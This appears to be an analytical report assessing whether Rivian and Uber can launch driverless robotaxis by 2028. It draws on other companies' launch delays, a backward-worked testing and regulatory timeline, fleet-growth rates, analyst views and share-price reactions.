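| Company | Testing on public roads began | First trips with nobody at the wheel | Driverless rides for the public | Date the company had announced |
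|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | 2015 | October 2020, Phoenix | End of 2018 |
| Cruise | 2015 | Late 2020 | 2022, San Francisco | End of 2019 |
| Motional | 2016 | 2021 | December 2026, Las Vegas | 2023 |
| Zoox | 2017 | 2023 | September 2025, Las Vegas | 2020 |
| Tesla | 2020 | 2025 | January 2026, Austin | 2020 |
| Nuro, in the Lucid Gravity | December 2025 | November 2026 | Planned for early 2027 | Late 2026 |

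Some of these dates make the companies' records look better than they were. Waymo's 2015 trip was a one-off demonstration, and it didn't test regularly with an empty driver's seat until 2017. Tesla's 2020 date is when selected customers first tried its supervised city driving. When Tesla opened its Austin service in 2025, an employee still rode in the passenger seat. Motional's record starts with nuTonomy, a startup that later became part of Motional.

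Waymo missed its announced date by just under two years. It opened a service in December 2018, but with safety drivers. Cruise was about two and a half years late, Motional about three, and Zoox and Tesla about five. Elon Musk had predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, but Tesla's Austin service started with a handful.

The median delay among those five companies is three years. The same delay would move Rivian's launch from late 2028 to late 2031, when it hopes to be in 25 cities. This forecast is crude because the sample is very small and most of these companies set their dates before anyone knew how to build a driverless taxi. But the table leaves out companies that gave up before launching, such as Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding in 2022.

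Reaching a large scale took even longer. Waymo passed 100,000 paid trips a week in August 2024, nearly four years after it opened to the public in Phoenix and 15 years after its first tests. No other American company has come close to that number of trips.

How Rivian's schedule compares with other companies' depends on the starting point. Rivian began work on its current system in about early 2022, so a launch in late 2028 would come almost seven years later, about as long as Cruise needed. But Rivian has spent those years on driver assistance. Measured from when safety drivers start testing a Level 4 system, which Rivian hasn't announced yet, the time to launch would be two years at most.

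### Whether learned systems are faster

The robotaxi that Nuro, Lucid and Uber are building together is the best evidence that the path to driverless service has become shorter. They announced the project in July 2025. *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) reports that Nuro began testing the car with safety drivers in December 2025 and removed them in November 2026. Employees will ride first and the public will follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

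Before removing the drivers, Nuro ran simulations and tested the empty car on a closed course in Las Vegas, including encounters with pedestrians and other drivers who ignored the right of way. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) also reported that the first driverless tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. These are mostly flat suburbs about an hour south of San Francisco, where Rivian plans to start, so Nuro hasn't yet shown that the car can handle that city. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) noted that the companies haven't said how many cars or miles the tests involve.

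In May, California allowed Nuro to test the Gravity without a driver, but Nuro kept drivers in the cars for another six months, evidently for reasons other than the permit. Something other than a permit will probably delay Rivian too, at least at this stage.

Motional is another encouraging case. It paused its service in 2024 and rebuilt its software around large learned models. In January 2026 it promised a driverless service in Las Vegas by the end of the year, and it launched the service about four weeks before that deadline. It now carries Uber's customers there with nobody at the wheel (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

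Tesla's path is the most like Rivian's, since both companies started with supervised driving in customers' cars. Tesla widely released its first end-to-end driving software in early 2024. Less than two years later, it carried customers in part of Austin with no employee in the car. Rivian plans to take about as long to go from releasing point-to-point driving to its first owners to opening the robotaxi service.

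These examples suggest that a learned system can adapt to a new car or a new city in a year or two, but all of these companies started with more experience than Rivian has now. Nuro had run delivery robots with nobody on board since 2018. Motional had tested without a driver in 2021. Tesla had more than three years of city driving by its customers before the 2024 release, from a fleet many times larger than Rivian's. Waymo, which has the most experience, still took about 13 months to open in Miami after announcing its plan in December 2024.

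So the newer methods make two years possible, but nobody has yet gone from having no city-driving product to a driverless service that quickly.

### Working backward from December 2028

Suppose Rivian and Uber open at the very end of 2028. The table gives the latest month in which each step could start, using these assumptions:

- Safety drivers test the car in each launch city for 12 months, one month longer than Nuro tested the Gravity.
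- Test cars with the final sensors, computer and backup systems spend three months on a closed track first.
- In Miami, Rivian tests without a driver for six months before carrying the public.
- In San Francisco, Rivian applies to the DMV two months after removing the driver and waits two months for a decision. The CPUC then takes nine months, or three if it moves quickly.

| Step | Miami | San Francisco, slow approval | San Francisco, quick approval | Rivian in December 2026 |
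|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final hardware in test cars | March 2027 | August 2026 | February 2027 | Lidar cars on the road, backup systems undisclosed |
| Testing with safety drivers | June 2027 | November 2026 | May 2027 | None announced |
| Testing without a driver | June 2028 | November 2027 | May 2028 | None announced |
| Application to the DMV | Not needed | January 2028 | July 2028 | Not yet possible |
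| Application to the CPUC | Not needed | March 2028 | September 2028 | Not yet possible |
| Paid driverless rides | December 2028 | December 2028 | December 2028 | |

A 2028 launch in Miami is still feasible. If Rivian puts safety drivers in robotaxi prototypes there in January 2027, it will have about five months to spare. That would cover one moderate setback, such as having to redesign a computer board, but probably not two.

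At Nuro's pace, Rivian could start later. Nuro needed 11 months with safety drivers and plans to open within about four months of removing them, for a total of up to about 15 months. On that schedule, September 2027 is probably the last month in which Rivian could start testing in Miami and still meet the December 2028 date without rushing the testing.

If approval is slow, Rivian is already too late to launch in San Francisco in 2028, unless it has been testing there without announcing it. If approval is quick, Rivian still needs final hardware in its test cars within about two months. Nuro's progress in California will show which assumption is better. If Nuro is charging for driverless rides there by the end of March 2027, approval can take far less than 13 months after a company removes the human driver. Nuro has an advantage, though, because it has held a DMV deployment permit for its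 delivery robots since 2020.

The table leaves out Uber's work. Remote assistance has to be ready before the first driverless trip, so for Miami, Uber would need trained staff and a tested connection to the R2 by June 2028. It would also need to choose a depot and order its power supply by about the end of 2027.

### From a first launch to 10,000 cars

Rivian and Uber promised only that service would begin in 2028, but some reports treat that year as the deadline for the whole first order of 10,000 cars. Engadget's *Rivian will provide 50,000 robotaxis to Uber* said all of them would be in San Francisco and Miami by then, and Schisgall (2026), in *Uber's Rivian Deal Advances AV Partnership Strategy*, described a commitment to deploy them by 2028.

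Waymo is the only useful guide to how quickly a fleet can grow. It had about 1,500 robotaxis in May 2025 and 3,800 a year later, so its fleet was doubling roughly every nine months. If Rivian and Uber started with 30 cars in December 2028 and grew at the same rate, they would have 480 at the end of 2031. If they started with 300, they would have 4,800. To grow from 30 to 10,000 by then, they would have to double the fleet about every four months.

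A small fleet can grow faster than a large one, and Uber already has the customers. But more cars also means more depots, more cities to prepare and a greater number of serious crashes to investigate. Even Waymo had well under 5,000 cars more than five years after it opened to the public.

Rivian's plan for new cities is even more ambitious. Sriram and Roy reported that in October Scaringe spoke of starting in a couple of cities and expanding to about 25 over roughly 18 months. If service starts at the end of 2028, Rivian would have to add more than one city a month and would finish in mid-2030, before the 2031 date in the announcement. Waymo took more than five years after opening in Phoenix to reach its sixth area, Miami, though it has added cities much faster since then.

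### What analysts and reporters think of the technology

The clearest positive judgment came from Seth Goldstein of the investment research firm Morningstar. The day Rivian and Uber announced the deal, he wrote that Rivian's software would improve enough to run "a geofenced robotaxi operation within a city", meaning one confined to a fixed area. IndustryWeek's *EV Notes* (2026), which quoted him, didn't say when he expected this. His prediction is modest enough that it would still come true if Rivian opened a small service in 2030.

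James Picariello of BNP Paribas thought the deal showed Uber's confidence in Rivian and supported Rivian's decision to develop autonomy in-house. He added that it confirmed Rivian "expects to reach" commercial Level 4 driving by 2028. That expectation was not in doubt, and confirming it does not show that Rivian will meet the date.

Eric Jackson, founder of the investment firm EMJ Capital, disagreed that the deal validated Rivian's technology and called it a test. He pointed out that Uber has several options besides Rivian, while Rivian is fully committed. The contract fits his description better, since most of the payments depend on results Rivian had not yet achieved.

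Independent writers on autonomy were harsher. *Uber Aims to Further Fragment the Robotaxi Market with Rivian Deal*, an article in the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, called the deal premature because no R2 robotaxi existed as a commercial product. It also asked whether the service areas would be large enough to make money and what the companies meant by "deployment", arguing that a service with safety drivers still in the cars is supervised and shouldn't count as a robotaxi launch. Rivian and Uber haven't publicly answered either question.

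The newsletter also doubted that Rivian, which built about 42,000 vehicles in 2025, could supply 10,000 robotaxis. That objection is weaker now, because Rivian made almost 20,000 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026.

CleanTechnica's *Uber Now Ordering Robotaxis from … Rivian?* (2026) called the announcement "the robotaxi hype of the week" and described the plan as little more than a dream. The Next Web was more neutral. It praised Rivian's control over the chip, software and factory, but left open whether the software would reach Level 4 in time.

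Even writers who like Rivian had doubts about the timeline. *Rivian's Robotaxi Deal With Uber Comes With a Lot of Strings Attached*, published on RivianTrackr, a site run by Jose Castillo, who owns a Rivian, called it extremely compressed. The article said that only Waymo had made a city robotaxi service work at scale, and only after years of supervised testing in limited areas. But it described Rivian's hardware and data strategy as sound.

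Another worry is that even a successful robotaxi service might not make people want to buy a Rivian. Axios' *The branding risk facing new robotaxi makers* (2026) used Jaguar as a warning. Jaguar's I-Pace carried Waymo's passengers for years, yet the investor Reilly Brennan said nobody got out of one wanting to buy a Jaguar. Rivian replied that the robotaxis would introduce its cars to millions of people. The comparison is a little unfair to Rivian, because the attraction in a Jaguar was Waymo's technology, whereas the R2 will use Rivian's own driving system.

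By autumn 2026, commentators had more evidence for judging Rivian's plans. Lambert wrote that the plan to give lidar R2s to employees first could be read as a delay. Castillo reported that Philbin planned to rely much more on large-scale simulation from 2027. In November, Castillo called the 9 December autonomy event decisive for Rivian's choice to build its own system instead of licensing Tesla's or using Nvidia's. Two weeks later, in *Rivian Universal Hands-Free at One Year, Point to Point Next*, Castillo (2026) still saw gaps to close in Universal Hands-Free, a year after owners got it.

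None of these people published measurements of how well Rivian's cars drive. They all judged the same announcements, contracts and demonstrations, so agreement among many analysts adds little to what one careful reader could work out. Castillo's opinion of the current software deserves somewhat more weight because he uses it every day, but he was judging supervised driving.

### What happened to the share price

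Many of the reactions newspapers reported were about Rivian's shares, which depend on much more than robotaxis. The share price could rise because the R2 sells well, or fall because Rivian needs to raise cash.

Rivian's shares fell after the December 2025 event, as Bloomberg reported, but that doesn't necessarily mean investors disliked the chip, because Morgan Stanley had also downgraded the stock that week. StockStory's *Rivian (RIVN) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2025) attributed a 5.6% fall to the downgrade. The bank's analyst, Andrew Percoco, expected an electric-vehicle "winter" to last through 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. He published his note on the Monday, three days before the event, so he can't have been reacting to what Rivian showed there.

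In August 2025, Morgan Stanley was concerned about whether Rivian could afford to compete in autonomy, citing the large amount of capital it would need, as *Rivian stock price target lowered to $12 from $13 at Morgan Stanley* (2025) reported. The bank also thought Rivian had potential in AI-based driving.

On 19 March 2026, the day of the Uber deal, Rivian's shares rose about 10% before settling at a gain of about 4%, Engadget reported. They fell about 6% the next day, to around $15.10, which wiped out the gain. With Rivian worth about $18.6 billion, the 4% rise had added roughly $700 million to its value. Investors might have thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, already expected the deal, or been reacting to a bad week for stocks.

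Analysts' ratings around the time of the deal differed widely. *Cantor Fitzgerald reiterates Neutral on Rivian stock after Uber deal* and Webull listed several of them:

| Firm | View of the shares | Target price | Connection with the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | Raised its estimate of fair value | $20, from $15 | Expects a robotaxi service in a limited area |
| Stifel | Buy | $20 | Already $20 in February, before the deal |
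| TD Cowen | Upgraded to Buy | $20 | Upgraded on 10 March, before the deal, over demand for the R2 |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | Neutral | Not given | Kept its rating after the deal |
| D.A. Davidson | Downgraded to Underperform | $14 | Downgraded before the deal |
| Morgan Stanley | Underweight | $12 | Kept its rating after the deal |

Among these firms, only Morningstar clearly raised its estimate because of the robotaxi. JPMorgan called the deal "mostly positive" but remained bearish on the shares, according to Yahoo Finance's *J.P.Morgan tweaks its bearish Rivian stock outlook after Uber deal*.

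Opinions on Uber's shares are even less useful for judging the R2, because Uber could do well with other companies' robotaxis even if Rivian never launched one. *Evercore ISI reiterates Outperform on Uber stock on Rivian deal* reported that the firm kept a price target of $150 for Uber, which was trading at about $76.

### The case for 2028

Other companies' records give little support to the idea that Rivian's control over its own chip, software and factories should save time. Supporters of the 2028 date usually start with that control, because if a camera is badly placed for the driving model, one company can both move the camera and retrain the model. Tesla had the same control and was five years late, while Nuro and Lucid, which are separate companies, went from their first supervised tests to driving with no one in the driver's seat in 11 months.

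The recordings from customers' cars are a better argument, though the amount of data clearly isn't enough to predict who will finish first. Waymo reached driverless service first with a fleet of hundreds and no customers' cars, even though Tesla had far more recordings than anyone. Such recordings may still help Rivian more than they helped earlier companies, because the methods for using them are much better now.

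Uber's money and orders also help. Axios said that the deals guarantee buyers while demand for electric cars is weak, and that the investment helps keep factories running while research continues. But the guarantee is conditional, and Uber will pay most of the money only after Rivian passes its tests.

Rivian also has a fairly generous schedule by recent standards. It gave itself about 33 months from the deal to the end of 2028, whereas Uber, Nuro and Lucid planned to launch within about 18 months of their deal and now expect to need up to 20. But Rivian has to use the extra year or so to learn everything Nuro had already learned from running cars without drivers.

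### The case against 2028

The strongest objection to the 2028 date is that Rivian has never run a car without a driver. This doesn't show that Rivian will fail, since every successful company once lacked that experience. But earlier companies needed years to find problems that appear only when nobody is there to help, such as how a car should behave after a collision. Although Rivian can read about those problems, hire people who worked on them and start in a very small area, it will still have to find others itself.

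Late hardware is a less serious problem for the launch than it looks, because robotaxi testing needs perhaps 100 cars and Rivian can build those long before customers get lidar. The delay mostly deprives Rivian of recordings from customers' lidar cars, which matter more for improving the car's self-driving than for starting the tests.

The unfinished Georgia factory is weaker still as an argument against 2028, since Illinois can supply the first cars.

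Rivian could run short of cash around the middle of 2028, just as it would be taking safety drivers out of the cars. Its available money and the expected Volkswagen loan would last until about then if it kept using cash at the rate it did in the first nine months of 2026.

In practice, the money should last longer. The federal loan will cover much of the spending on the Georgia factory, and the R2 is becoming cheaper to build. Rivian's cost per vehicle fell by more than $12,000 between the second and third quarters, though Sriram and Roy reported that the company still loses money on each one. Rivian could also sell more shares, as it did in July. But if R2 sales disappoint, Rivian would have to split scarce money between robotaxis and the cars that keep it in business.

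### Uber's other suppliers

Uber has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers, AiSeek reported. The often-quoted figure of more than 25 autonomous-vehicle partners also includes delivery and freight. These are the main arrangements for carrying passengers:

| Supplier | Where | Status or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin, Atlanta | Driverless service running |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Driverless service running since December 2026 |
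| Nuro and Lucid | San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless tests, launch due in early 2027 |
| Nvidia and Stellantis | Los Angeles and San Francisco first | Planned for the first half of 2027, 28 cities by 2028 |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, then Los Angeles | Planned for summer 2026 and 2027 |
| Wayve and Nissan | Tokyo | Planned for late 2026 |
| Rivian | San Francisco, Miami | Planned for 2028 |

Uber can believe in this strategy without being confident in any particular supplier. Suppose it had six suppliers, each with an independent 40% chance of running a good service by the end of 2028. Each would probably fail, but there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. The real chances aren't independent, since a new law or one terrible crash could delay everyone, but having several suppliers still improves the odds that one succeeds. Khosrowshahi called the targets for the Rivian deal "ambitious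 but achievable", which is compatible with expecting a delay.

Uber's financial commitment is some evidence of confidence, because it didn't invest in every company whose robotaxis it lists. Mathews noted that Uber will also own the Rivian and Lucid cars, so it will lose money if they sit idle or wear out early. But Uber also promised Lucid $300 million and ordered 20,000 of its cars, twice as many as it ordered from Rivian.

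So far, Uber hasn't risked much on the R2. At November's share price, the stake it bought for $300 million was worth about $265 million, a paper loss of about $35 million. Uber's robotaxi order is still conditional.

Uber also benefits from the deal even if Rivian is late. The Road to Autonomy suspected that Uber mainly wanted to keep the market divided among many suppliers, all on its app, so that Waymo and Tesla couldn't squeeze it out. It thought this was the right strategy for Uber but was unsure about Rivian's side of the deal. Morgan Stanley's analysts similarly observed that Uber was adding partners as Waymo opened in more cities. They said Uber would now have to show that it could help those partners grow faster.

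Uber's other suppliers also compete with Rivian for trips. If Nuro and Nvidia keep to their plans, Uber will have two other robotaxi systems in the San Francisco area more than a year before the R2 arrives. According to Castillo, Rivian's software fee depends on how much Uber uses Rivian's cars. Rivian would therefore earn less if passengers rode in the other suppliers' cars instead.
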